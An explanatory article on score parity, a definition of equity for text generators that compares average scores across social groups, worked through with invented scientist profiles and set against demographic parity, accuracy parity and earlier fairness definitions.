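# Score parity: defining equity in generated text by equal scores across groups

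## What does it mean to treat groups equally in generated text?

Score parity is a formal definition of equity for systems that generate text. Sicilia and Alikhani (2023) proposed it for dialogue systems, such as chatbots, in *Learning to Generate Equitable Text in Dialogue from Biased Training Data*, but it applies to any program that writes. Roughly, a system satisfies score parity when its texts get the same average score whether or not a given social group is involved. The score can be any numerical measure of a text, such as how toxic it is or how warmly it praises someone.

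Most formal work on fairness in machine learning began with programs that make or advise on decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. Researchers had workable definitions of equal treatment for those programs well before chatbots were widely used. Those definitions fit generated text badly, and score parity is an attempt to keep what was useful in them.

### Contexts, texts and scores

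A university might use a system to write short profiles of scientists for its website. An editor types in a scientist's name and a few facts about their career, and the system returns a paragraph. The name and facts are the context, which is the general term for whatever a system receives before it writes. In other systems, the context might be an image, a topic or the earlier part of a conversation.

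The same context does not always produce the same paragraph. A language model, the kind of program behind current chatbots, builds a text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the context and everything written so far, and then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole text d in context c is the product of the steps:

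P(d | c) = p(w₁ | c) × p(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | c, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Mathematically, a text generator is a rule that assigns each context a probability distribution over texts. If an editor asks ten times for a paragraph about the same chemist, perhaps three of the paragraphs will mention her children. Equal treatment therefore has to be a property of the distribution, and a single paragraph, whether sexist or faultless, is weak evidence about the system.

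An evaluation has to average over many contexts as well as many runs, because a small change in wording can change the result. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. A user asked for five projects for "ECE", which the chatbot sometimes took as education and sometimes as engineering. The mix of the two readings shifted when the researchers varied the user's name, but the difference between names disappeared when they also changed "5" to "some" in the request. Testing only one of the two wordings would have given the wrong idea of the system.

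Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, define a protected attribute as the identity trait that members of a social group share, such as gender, race or religion. Sicilia and Alikhani represent it as a variable A, which is 1 if the context involves the group and 0 if it does not. For the profiles, A = 1 when the subject is a woman. A = 0 means "not a woman" rather than "a man", so the same scheme can handle attributes with more than two values. For race, one compares Black with not Black, then Asian with not Asian, and so on.

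The value of A is usually clear from the editor's facts. It may be unclear when the context is a blurry photograph, and in such cases Sicilia and Alikhani treat A as a random draw that depends on the context. In the profiles, A is an attribute of the scientist being described, but it can also belong to someone outside the text, such as the user who asked the question in the ChatGPT example.

A scoring function is a rule that gives each text a number from 0 to 1, and a scorer is the tool that computes that number. Often the scorer is a classifier. To build one for toxicity, developers collect many comments, ask people to mark the toxic ones, and adjust a model until its outputs match the marks as closely as possible. Given a new text, the model turns the words into numbers, combines them into a single number, and converts that to a value between 0 and 1. Developers treat the result as an estimate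 of how likely a person would be to call the text toxic.

The scores being compared can be very small. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of German, used Google's toxicity classifier, the Perspective API, to score descriptions of people written by eight language models. The average scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.06, and for every model the averages for women and men were the same to two decimal places. For two of the models, the difference between the genders was still statistically significant.

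A scorer for a profile of a chemist might measure agency, the extent to which a text presents a person as someone who leads and achieves rather than someone who helps and supports. Toxicity is probably the wrong thing to measure here, since a polite paragraph can still slight someone. If a classifier marks six of the ten sentences in a profile as agentic, the profile scores 0.6. The material for *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in student writing done with language models, includes a short biography with both kinds of language. Its subject "directed tournaments" for a debate club and also stayed late to help struggling first-year students. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (2024) reports that biographies of men contained more agentic language than biographies of women, whether people or models had written them, and that the gaps were widest in the models' texts.

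### Two kinds of parity for decisions

If a bank's past decisions discriminated against Black applicants, a classifier that learns to imitate those decisions will discriminate too. In *Classifying without discriminating* (2009), Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed changing as few of the recorded outcomes as possible to remove the bias from the records, then training the classifier on the altered records. They tried this on a set of credit approvals. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) found that discrimination can survive the more obvious remedy of deleting the column for race or sex, because other columns often contain much the same information.

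To say when the bias is gone one needs a measure, and theirs is a subtraction. They give a table of ten job applicants in which four of the five men get the job and two of the five women do. The discrimination is 4/5 − 2/5, or 40 percentage points. Demographic parity, which many authors call statistical parity, is the requirement that this difference be zero. With Ŷ for the classifier's output, and Ŷ = 1 for a favourable one:

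P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The formula does not take into account whether the decisions were right. This matters when the groups have different base rates, meaning the share of each group for whom the favourable answer is correct. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay it. The table shows three policies for the bank, which always lends first to the applicants most likely to repay.

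| Policy | Loans to men | Loans to women | Wrong decisions, men | Wrong decisions, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to exactly those who would repay | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Lend to 60 in each group | 60 | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| Lend to 50 in each group | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 |

A bank that never makes a mistake fails demographic parity by 20 points. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, therefore discuss an alternative, accuracy parity, which requires the same error rate in each group. With Y for the correct answer:

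P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A = 0) = P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A = 1)

The faultless bank satisfies accuracy parity because its error rate is zero for both groups. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes more generally that accuracy parity allows the perfect predictor even when base rates differ. Lending to 60 people in each group satisfies demographic parity but fails accuracy parity, because all 20 mistakes concern women.

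Lending to 50 in each group passes both tests, but the bank is now wrong about a tenth of all applicants. It refuses ten men who would have repaid and lends to ten women who will not. Zhao and Gordon proved that under demographic parity the error rates of the two groups must add up to at least the difference in base rates, here 0.2. This is because a group's error rate cannot be smaller than the difference between the share who get a loan and the share who would repay. If both groups have the same approval rate r, their error rates add up to at least |r − 0.6| + |r − 0.4|, which is never below 0.2.

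Accuracy parity is not always the better definition, because it depends on the recorded answers being correct. Kamiran and Calders were worried about cases where they were not. If an employer favoured white men for board positions, a classifier that agrees perfectly with the employer's records is perfectly accurate but reproduces the discrimination. The law also sometimes requires equal outcomes where the difference between groups is real. Kamiran and Calders cite the European Court of Justice's ruling that, from December 2012, insurers may not charge women less than men, even though male drivers have higher accident rates.

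### From decisions to paragraphs

Both definitions still apply unchanged to a language model used as a classifier. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) imposes them on models that answer questions such as whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and treats social bias in generated text as a separate line of research. The profile writer falls under that other research.

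Measuring demographic parity requires counting favourable decisions, but a profile contains no decision. Eloundou and colleagues note that statistical parity applies only where there is a classification decision. We can create one by asking a yes-or-no question about each text, such as whether it mentions the subject's family. But there are endlessly many such questions, and a system may treat the groups alike on one and very differently on another.

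Accuracy parity needs a correct answer to compare with, and most writing doesn't have one. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort short English requests that people had sent to a chatbot into 26,070 open-ended requests, which allow many good answers, and 8,817 closed ones. By that count, roughly three in four requests have no single right response. The profiles are a mixed case because a date of birth is right or wrong, but a paragraph about a chemist can be written well in many ways.

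A further difficulty, peculiar to language, is that some words should reveal the group. Sicilia and Alikhani give the examples of gendered pronouns and religious terminology, which must follow the protected attribute for the text to be correct. Suppose the yes-or-no question is whether a profile refers to its subject as "she". The right rate is close to 100 per cent for women and close to zero for men, so the base rates differ by almost 1. By Zhao and Gordon's bound, any system with equal rates must then have error rates that add up to almost 1. For example, a system that wrote "she" for everybody would satisfy demographic parity on this question but misgender every man.

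Removing references to the group from the text doesn't help either. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) imagine a sentence saying that Alice had an easy time on a trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. Replacing "Portugal" with "a country" removes the explanation, because the reader can no longer infer that Alice went to Brazil and spoke the language.

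A biased profile also does a different kind of harm from a biased loan decision. The loan decision is a harm of allocation, in which members of a group lose access to a resource or an opportunity. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) gives employment, finance and housing as the usual settings. The profile is primarily a harm of representation. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) starts from a definition of this harm in which a system shows some groups in a less favourable light than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. Harms of representation can lead to harms of allocation, as when a prize committee reads the profiles.

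Researchers disagree about how much of the older framework still applies to generated text. Anthis and colleagues argue that no general-purpose language model can be fair in the sense of the group measures. A parity measure is an average over some population, such as the loan applicants of one country, and a model used for everything from emails to fairy tales has no identifiable population to average over. Gallegos and colleagues think researchers can often apply the traditional notions to generated text by attaching a score to each output and comparing the scores across groups, and they observe that many studies of bias already do so. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because the argument about populations is an objection to promising fairness in every possible use. Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend evaluations for specific contexts, and writing profiles of scientists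 for one website is a very specific context.

Sicilia and Alikhani start from an informal requirement: "The system uses language in the same way, regardless of protected attribute." They deliberately leave "way" vague so that each application can define it. Journalists who write profiles face a similar choice. The science journalist Ann Finkbeiner, tired of a storyline she had seen too often in articles about women, decided that her next profile of an astronomer would leave out the husband's job, the childcare and even the fact that the astronomer was a woman. In an interview for Scientific American's *The Feminist Test We Keep Failing*, she says she planned to pretend that her subject "was just an astronomer". The psychologist Susan Gelman welcomed the aim but thought that journalists might do better to ask male scientists about their personal lives too. Either policy, applied consistently,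 would give family life the same amount of space in profiles of men and women, though the two policies would produce quite different profiles. Neither would determine whether women get the same credit for their discoveries, or require writers to stop using the word "she". Each application therefore has to specify which aspects of the language should be the same.

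## What exactly does score parity require?

Sicilia and Alikhani leave that choice to the scoring function, s. Once someone has chosen s, the requirement is a single equation:

E[s(D, 0) | A = 0] = E[s(D, 1) | A = 1]

D is the text, and E stands for expectation, which is an average weighted by probability. The vertical bar restricts the average, so that the left side covers only contexts that do not involve the group and the right side only contexts that do. The absolute difference between the two sides is the parity gap:

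Δ = |E[s(D, 0) | A = 0] − E[s(D, 1) | A = 1]|

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the gap does too. Score parity holds only if the gap is exactly zero, but the size of the gap lets developers compare two systems or check whether a new version is better. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) uses the term "parity gap" differently, to mean the average difference between a model's preferences for two targets, which runs from −1 to 1.

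### Ten profiles

The equation describes a procedure with several random steps. For the profile writer, the procedure draws a context C at random from editors' requests and determines A from C. The system then writes a text D for that context, and the scorer computes s(D, A). The parity gap is the difference, over many repetitions, between the average score when A = 0 and the average score when A = 1.

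Here are ten invented profiles with their agency scores.

| Subject | Gender | A | Agency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomer | Woman | 1 | 0.6 |
| Chemist | Woman | 1 | 0.4 |
| Geologist | Woman | 1 | 0.3 |
| Botanist | Woman | 1 | 0.3 |
| Physicist | Man | 0 | 0.8 |
| Engineer | Man | 0 | 0.7 |
| Statistician | Man | 0 | 0.6 |
| Zoologist | Man | 0 | 0.6 |
| Pharmacologist | Man | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ecologist | Nonbinary | 0 | 0.4 |

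The women's scores add up to 1.6, an average of 0.4. The other six add up to 3.6, an average of 0.6. The gap is therefore 0.2, although the astronomer scores higher than two of the people in the other pile. (Strictly speaking, the expectations cover everything the system might write, and ten profiles give only a rough estimate of them.)

It helps to write each average out context by context. If the text and the attribute are independent once the context is known, then

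E[s(D, a) | A = a] = Σ P(C = c | A = a) × E[s(D, a) | C = c]

where the sum runs over all contexts c. The first factor is how common a context is within the group, and the second is the average score of what the system writes in that context. A gap can come from either of them. The formula also covers contexts in which the attribute is uncertain. If a photograph shows a woman with probability 0.7, texts about it count towards both averages, with a weight proportional to 0.7 in one and to 0.3 in the other.

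### What the equation implies

Because the attribute belongs to the context, a woman who requests a profile of Einstein supplies a context with A = 0, unless the system also receives some sign of her gender and the evaluators define A by it. A = 0 can also mean that the text is about nobody in particular. In Sicilia and Alikhani's example of an educational dialogue, A = 1 when the topic is a female scientist and A = 0 when it is science in general. Score parity then compares conversations about women with all other conversations.

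The equation is also stricter than the example that motivates it. Sicilia and Alikhani ask that conversations about Muslims be no more toxic than other conversations. A system that was unusually polite about Muslims would meet that demand but still have a parity gap under the equation, because the absolute value counts a difference in either direction. Anyone who reports a gap should therefore say which group's average was higher.

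Score parity compares averages, so random scoring errors don't affect it if they cancel out within each group. Suppose the scorer rates each profile 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability, whoever the subject is. Individual scores become less reliable, but each group's expected score stays the same, and so does the gap between groups. Sicilia and Alikhani use this property to distinguish biased data from data that are merely noisy. Errors that don't cancel out can change the gap, as when a scorer marks down only women's profiles.

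The scoring function has two inputs, the text and the attribute A. An agency score is attribute-blind, meaning it ignores A, but some scores need it. For example, whether "she" is a pronoun error depends on whom the profile describes, so the same sentence can score 0 (no error) in a profile of a woman and 1 in a profile of a man. If all ten profiles above use the right pronouns, every error score is 0 and so is the parity gap.

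The ten profiles would then be inequitable in agency and equitable in pronouns. Sicilia and Alikhani define bias as "the absence of equity", so calling a set of texts biased in their sense requires naming a score. The definition applies to any joint distribution of contexts and texts, including a collection of human conversations.

This definition of bias comes just after that of an "equitable goal", a training target that must satisfy score parity and be balanced, with A = 1 as likely as A = 0. Read literally, this definition would make a collection with two men for every woman biased, even if everyone had the same score. Score parity alone doesn't have that consequence, because it averages within each group. Doubling the number of profiles with A = 0, at the same scores, would leave the gap at 0.2.

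### More than two groups

For race or religion, Sicilia and Alikhani compute a separate gap between each group and everyone else, and call the texts equitable for all groups if every gap is zero. If the score is attribute-blind and each context belongs to exactly one group, zero gaps guarantee equal scores across all groups, even though no two groups are compared directly.

Write mₖ for the average score of group k, pₖ for its share of the contexts, and m for the overall average. The average of everyone outside the group is (m − pₖmₖ)/(1 − pₖ). Subtracting this from mₖ gives the gap:

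Δₖ = |mₖ − m| / (1 − pₖ)

The gap is zero only when the group's average equals the overall average. If that is true of every group, all the averages are equal. Checking a single group is not enough. If three groups of equal size have averages of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.4, the middle group has a gap of zero even though the averages differ.

Nonzero gaps are harder to interpret because they depend on the mix of groups in the rest. Suppose a system's texts about Catholics and about Jews each have an average toxicity of 0.1, and its texts about Muslims average 0.4. The table gives the gaps for two mixes of contexts.

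| Group | Average toxicity | Gap if the groups are equal in size | Gap if the shares are 45, 45 and 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholics | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.055 |
| Jews | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.055 |
| Muslims | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

When the groups are equal in size, Catholics are compared with a rest that is half Jewish and half Muslim and has an average of 0.25. When Muslims make up only 10 per cent of the contexts, that average falls to 0.085/0.55, or about 0.155, and the gap for Catholics shrinks by almost two thirds, even though the system's output hasn't changed. Two evaluators could therefore report quite different gaps for the same group and the same system because one of them sampled more contexts about Muslims. The gap for Muslims stays at 0.30 because the other two groups have the same average.

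Zero gaps guarantee less when the score uses the attribute. Suppose the score counts an error when a text about a member of a religious group omits that religion, or when a text about someone else wrongly mentions it. If one in five texts about Jews omits their religion and one in five of the other texts wrongly mentions Judaism, the error rates are equal and the gap is zero. If the system never makes either error for Catholics or Muslims, their gaps are also zero, even though Jews are the only one of the three groups whose religion is omitted.

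Comparing each group with the rest is one of several options. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (2021), a study of fairness metrics for language systems, also covers measures that compare a group with a background score and measures that use all the groups' scores at once. An example of the last kind is the difference between the highest and lowest group averages, which is 0.3 for both mixes in the table.

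### Two earlier definitions

Researchers had already tried to define fairness for generated text. Liu, Dacon and colleagues (2019), in *Does Gender Matter?*, worked on chatbots and used pairs of what they call parallel contexts. They took a message that contained words such as "he", "dad" or "hero" and replaced those words with "she", "mom" or "heroine". Write Rₘ for the chatbot's reply to the male version and R_f for its reply to the female one. The chatbot is fair in terms of a measurement M if

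E[M(Rₘ)] = E[M(R_f)]

where the averages run over all the pairs. In one of their examples, someone remarks that "he" has a cute laugh and smile, and the chatbot agrees that he is the sweetest. With "she" in the message, the reply calls her cute but "kinda evil". Liu and colleagues built 300,000 such pairs from Twitter conversations and ran them through two chatbots. An automatic detector marked 36.8 per cent of one chatbot's replies as offensive when the message had male words, and 40.1 per cent when it had female words. For race, they replaced standard English with African American English, for example "this" with "dis", so the attribute in that test was really the dialect of the message.

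Liu and colleagues' equation looks much like score parity, and it is the special case in which half the contexts are the male versions and half the female ones, A records which is which, and the score is attribute-blind. Sicilia and Alikhani acknowledge the earlier definition and describe theirs as more general, mainly because it allows any type of context, such as a photograph, which has no pronoun to swap. The measurements also differ. Liu and colleagues score only the reply, so they can't detect that a chatbot has called a woman "he".

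In practice, the most important difference is that parallel contexts hold everything except the group constant. Suppose the profile writer gives early-career scientists an agency score of 0.3 and senior scientists 0.7, regardless of gender. Three quarters of the women on the website are early in their careers, compared with a quarter of the others. The women then average 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.4 and the others 0.6, the same gap of 0.2 as in the ten profiles. Changing the gender in any one request would not change the score, so the system passes Liu and colleagues' test but fails score parity. Whether such a system treats women unfairly is debatable, and the gap alone is not enough to settle the question.

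Yeo and Chen (2020), in *Defining and Evaluating Fair Natural Language Generation*, made a demand on every pair of prompts separately. They adapted individual fairness, a principle from work on classifiers by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, which says that similar people should get similar outcomes. For any two prompts u and v, with b as the measure of bias in the resulting text, they require

|E[b(u)] − E[b(v)]| ≤ d(u, v)

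where d(u, v) is the distance between the prompts. Prompts that differ only in the subject's demographic group should count as close together. This catches something that averages over contexts miss. Suppose a system scores a male chemist 0.2 higher than an identical female chemist, and a male nurse 0.2 lower than an identical female nurse. If the two jobs are equally common for both genders, the differences cancel, and both score parity and the definition of Liu and colleagues are satisfied. The requirement of Yeo and Chen fails if the distance between the matched prompts is less than 0.2.

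The drawback is that somebody has to define the distance. Counting changed words won't work because, as Yeo and Chen point out, it makes "woman" as close to "potato" as to "man". In their own experiment, they gave two language models from 2019, GPT-2 and XLNet, four pairs of openings such as "She works as" and "He works as", and collected 25 completions of each. They then scored the occupation in each completion by how strongly its word embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word's meaning, leaned towards the female side. GPT-2 averaged 0.096 after the female openings and 0.009 after the male ones, and XLNet averaged 0.099 and −0.005. But Yeo and Chen never gave the distance between "She works as" and "He works as" a number, so we can't tell whether the definition permits these differences of roughly 0.1.

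Sicilia and Alikhani mention Yeo and Chen's work only among techniques adapted from the study of models' internal representations. That fits the embedding-based score used in the experiment, but Yeo and Chen's definition is about the texts a system produces, so it is closer to score parity than the classification suggests. They also deliberately leave the meaning of "bias" open, much as Sicilia and Alikhani leave "way" open.

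### How others have used the definition

The survey by Gallegos and colleagues lists score parity among metrics that use a classifier to score generated text. It describes the metric as using a toxicity or sentiment classifier to measure whether a model's language stays consistent when the protected attribute changes. This description is narrower than the original definition, in which toxicity and sentiment are only examples. Sicilia and Alikhani's experiment used neither and instead scored whether gendered words were correct. The survey's formula is as general as the original, with an unspecified scoring function that may take the attribute as an input, but a reader who relied on the description could still conclude that score parity doesn't apply to pronouns or agency.

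The survey makes two other changes. It calls the gap itself "score parity", so a high score parity is a bad result. It also compares one named group with another instead of with everyone else. For the ten profiles, comparing women with men gives a gap of 0.24, because leaving out the nonbinary ecologist raises the comparison group's average from 0.6 to 0.64.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, moved further from the original definition. They cite Sicilia and Alikhani for the average score gap, but their scores are a language model's ratings of job candidates and student essays, not ratings of text the model has written. They also keep the sign of the gap, which shows which group scored higher. They tested on ten models whether the gap predicts which groups get chosen when the highest-rated candidates fill a limited number of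 places. The correlation between the score gap and the gap in selection rates was 0.89 for essays but only 0.13 for résumés. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the shape of the distributions may explain the difference, since the résumé ratings were heavily skewed and had more extreme outliers. Selection depends on the top of the ranking, and two groups with the same average can have very different numbers of people there.

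## How does the scoring function decide what must stay the same?

Under this definition, any rule that returns a number from 0 to 1 counts as a scoring function, even one that gives every text 0.5. With that rule, both groups average 0.5, so the parity gap is zero and every system passes, including one that insults each woman it describes.

The opposite extreme is to demand parity under every attribute-blind score at once. Write P₀ for the distribution of texts when A = 0 and P₁ for the distribution when A = 1. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of texts:

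TV = max |P₀(S) − P₁(S)|

where S ranges over all sets of texts. The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when no text ever appears in both groups.

This distance is also the largest parity gap that any attribute-blind score can produce. Before we take the absolute value, the gap is a sum over all texts d:

E[s(D) | A = 0] − E[s(D) | A = 1] = Σ s(d) × [P₀(d) − P₁(d)]

The sum is largest when s is 1 for every text that is more likely under A = 0 than under A = 1, and 0 for every other text. It then equals P₀(S) − P₁(S), where S is the set of texts that score 1. Swapping the 0s and 1s gives a gap of the same size in the other direction.

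For example, suppose that 50 per cent of the profiles of women open with the subject's research, 20 per cent with her teaching and 30 per cent with her family, while the figures for everyone else are 70, 20 and 10 per cent. The total variation distance between the two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences, which is 0.2. *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (2024) also notes this equivalence. If the scoring function gives 1 to profiles that open with research and 0 to the rest, the groups' average scores differ by the full 0.2, but if it gives 1 only to profiles that open with teaching, the averages are equal.

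Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, used this distance for a related problem, in which a company sells data about people and can't control what the buyers do with it. They proved that the demographic parity gap of any classifier built on the data is at most the best result of an adversary who guesses each person's group from the data. The adversary's result is the share of correct guesses in one group plus the share in the other, minus 1. The same reasoning works for texts. If a reader who sees only the profiles guesses correctly for 80 per cent of the women and 80 per cent of the others, then scoring each profile 1 when the reader guesses "woman" and 0 otherwise gives a gap of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

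Parity under every score would mean that nobody could guess the group from the text better than by chance. If a system writes "she" about every woman and nobody else, the total variation distance between the two groups' texts is 1, the worst possible value. Removing the pronouns would not be enough to achieve parity. If 40 per cent of the women on the website are biologists, compared with 20 per cent of the others, and every profile names the person's field, a score for mentioning biology has a gap of 0.2. The system could close that gap only by omitting or misstating what some people study.

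Requiring parity on a smaller family of scores can be just as strict. In *Learning fair representation with a parametric integral probability metric*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied simple scores for data made up of lists of numbers. Each score multiplies the numbers by weights, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve. They proved that if every score of this form has a gap of zero, the two groups' distributions must be identical. With very large weights, such a score is almost 1 on one side of a boundary and almost 0 on the other. Equal averages then mean that each side of every possible straight boundary contains the same share of both groups, and those shares determine the whole distribution. Language models represent texts as lists of numbers, so requiring parity on all these scores would rule out any group difference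 that those numbers record.

A usable version of score parity has to rest on a few scores, and choosing them means choosing which differences to allow. If two texts have the same score, a system can write one about women and the other about men without affecting the gap in average scores. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* describes 22 earlier metrics by how they score a set of examples and how they compare the scores, for instance by a difference or a ratio. Score parity always uses the absolute difference between two averages, so the main choice left is the scoring function.

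### What six scores allow

The table lists six scores that an evaluator could apply to the profiles of scientists. For each score, the last column gives something that could differ between the profiles of women and those of everyone else while the gap in scores stays at zero.

| Score | A high score means that | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | The text is abusive | Whether polite profiles praise research or kindness |
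| Sentiment | The wording is cheerful | Whether the cheerful words are about the subject |
| Regard | Readers will think well of the subject | Which of the subject's qualities they admire |
| Mention of the group | The text contains a word for the group | Everything else, including insults |
| Error in mentioning the group | The text omits the group wrongly or mentions it wrongly | How often the text mentions the group |
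| Task quality | The text is relevant, complete, accurate and clear | Pronouns, details and perhaps tone |

Some systems produce very few toxic texts, so their toxicity rates can differ little between groups. In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026) had three small language models complete openings from Wikipedia articles. They counted a completion as toxic if a classifier rated it above 0.5 on any of six kinds of toxic language. For every model, fewer than half a per cent of the completions were toxic for each gender and race they compared. The threshold also affects what parity requires, because parity on a yes-or-no score equalises only the share of texts above the threshold. A system could raise one group's ratings from 0.1 to 0.4 without changing the measured gap.

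A toxicity score also depends on a particular tool. The German study of eight language models used Google's Perspective API, whose *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. After that, researchers won't be able to score a new model on the same scale.

Sentiment can be scored in ordinary texts as well as abusive ones. VADER, a sentiment analyser used in many bias studies, looks up each word's value in a list of positive and negative words, then combines the values using rules about context. Its scores run from −1 to 1, so fitting them to the definition means adding 1 and dividing by 2, which also halves every gap between scores.

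*The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) proposed regard because the tone of a sentence may have little to do with the person it describes. In its examples, XYZ stands for a member of some group. "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has positive sentiment but shows low regard for XYZ. "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" has negative sentiment but shows high regard. If a system wrote sentences of the first kind about women and of the second kind about men, women would have the higher average sentiment and men the higher average regard.

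Sheng and colleagues asked three people to label each of 360 sentences from language models for sentiment and regard. For sentences about how others saw a person, such as those beginning "XYZ was known for", the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.95. For sentences about jobs it was only 0.70, because writers often describe a job in neutral words even when many people look down on it. Under the labelling guidelines, working as a doctor shows positive regard for XYZ, while working as a waitress has no clear effect. Equal regard can therefore require a system to give both groups equally prestigious jobs, which may or may not be reasonable when the context already states the job. Sheng and colleagues warned that studies relying on sentiment may underestimate bias.

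The choice of scoring function can also change which system looks better. Tenorio and colleagues found that VaultGemma had a smaller gender gap than Gemma-2-2B on regard (0.75 percentage points against 3.98) but a larger one on sentiment (2.60 against 2.25).

After choosing regard, an evaluator has to turn labels into numbers. One option is to give 1 to positive labels, 0.5 to neutral ones and 0 to negative ones. Another is to score only how likely the regard is to be negative. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) starts from that probability and subtracts the corresponding probability for a reference text from Wikipedia, since some of those texts are themselves negative for historical reasons. Suppose half of the women's profiles show positive regard and half negative, while everyone else's are neutral. The first coding gives a gap of zero, but scoring 1 for a negative label and 0 for any other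 gives a gap of 0.5. Something similar happened among the job sentences that people labelled for Sheng and colleagues, where Black people received both more positive and more negative labels than White people.

A single number for regard can hide other differences too. Friedman, Wheelock and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Social Regard*, score each person or topic in a text separately on three scales: whether the writer opposes or advocates the target, presents the target as harmful or helpful to others, and presents the target as a victim or a recipient of help. Their main example is "How can they do this to the children??" An ordinary sentiment analyser would just label this negative. Their model scores the writer as opposing "they" and considering them harmful, and as advocating for the children and seeing them as victims.

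The profiles could score equally on the first scale but not on the others. A system might support every scientist it writes about, but present the men as people who help their colleagues and the women as people who have suffered setbacks. Regard, as Sheng and colleagues define it, might miss some of this difference. Under their guidelines, XYZ being murdered by a neighbour has no effect on regard, because the reader learns nothing from it about XYZ's character. The victim scale of Friedman and colleagues is meant for that kind of information.

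A task-quality score allows much more variety. In *AccessEval* (2025), a test for disability bias, a language model judges whether answers are relevant, complete, accurate and clear. Under such a score, the system can write "she" in one profile and "he" in another, and choose different details for each person, as long as the results are equally good. But a complete and accurate profile can still patronise its subject, and a judge that looks only at the four criteria might give it full marks. *AccessEval* also reports VADER sentiment and regard, which could reveal some of this condescension.

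### Recovering the two older definitions

An attribute-blind score that is always 0 or 1 turns score parity into demographic parity. The average of a list of 0s and 1s is the share of 1s, so the requirement becomes

P(s(D) = 1 | A = 0) = P(s(D) = 1 | A = 1)

This is the formula for demographic parity, with s(D) in place of the classifier's output Ŷ. Sicilia and Alikhani point out that the two settings differ in what is trained. A bank, for example, trains a classifier to treat a given set of applicants fairly. With generated text, developers keep the scoring function s fixed and train the system that produces the texts.

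Zhao and Gordon define demographic parity as independence between the output and the group. Equal averages guarantee this if the output can only be 0 or 1. If the output is a graded score, such as sentiment, that can fall anywhere in between, equal averages don't guarantee parity because two groups can have the same average but different distributions of scores.

The mention detector, v, is a simple attribute-blind score. It gives a text 1 if the text mentions the group and 0 otherwise. For female gender, Sicilia and Alikhani used a list of nine words, including "she", "her" and "girl". The detector responds to a word regardless of whom it refers to, so a man's profile would score 1 if it described his wife's career with the word "her". Even a perfect detector would be a strange basis for parity here, because equal scores would require the system to use female words as often in everyone else's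 profiles as in women's.

Sicilia and Alikhani therefore compare the detector's result with the attribute:

s(D, A) = |A − v(D)|

This error score is 0 if the two agree and 1 if they don't. A text about a woman that contains no female word gets a 1, as does a text about someone else that contains one. The average score in each group is its error rate, so score parity now requires

P(v(D) ≠ A | A = 0) = P(v(D) ≠ A | A = 1)

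This has the form of accuracy parity, with v(D) as the prediction and A as the correct answer. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* left out metrics that depend on predicting the protected attribute, which it treated as a specialised type found in image captioning and text generation. Score parity can include them because the scoring function may take A as an input.

Using A as the correct answer assumes that a text should mention the group whenever A = 1. This is doubtful if A only records that the subject is a woman, because some good texts have no reason to mention gender. Sicilia and Alikhani dealt with this in an experiment where a system played a game, asking questions about a picture to identify an object. They set A = 1 for female gender only if every human conversation about that picture contained at least one female word, so leaving out gender counted as an error only when all those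 conversations had mentioned it. But if a picture shows a woman and even one of the human conversations contained no female words, A = 0, and a system that correctly writes "she" is marked wrong.

### Three writers

The mention detector and the error score seem like two reasonable ways of checking how a system refers to gender. They conflict almost completely. Let m be the rate of missed mentions, the share of texts with A = 1 that don't mention the group. Let f be the rate of wrong mentions, the share of texts with A = 0 that do:

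m = P(v(D) = 0 | A = 1)

f = P(v(D) = 1 | A = 0)

Texts with A = 1 mention the group at a rate of 1 − m, and texts with A = 0 at a rate of f. The gap under the mention detector is therefore

|(1 − m) − f| = |1 − m − f|

Under the error score, the averages are m when A = 1 and f when A = 0, so the gap is

|m − f|

The first gap is zero only if m + f = 1, and the second only if m = f, so both are zero only if m = f = 1/2. The table shows three profile writers, with female gender as the attribute.

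| Writer | m | f | Mention gap | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses female words for every woman and for nobody else | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Never mentions gender | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin for each profile to decide whether to use female words | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

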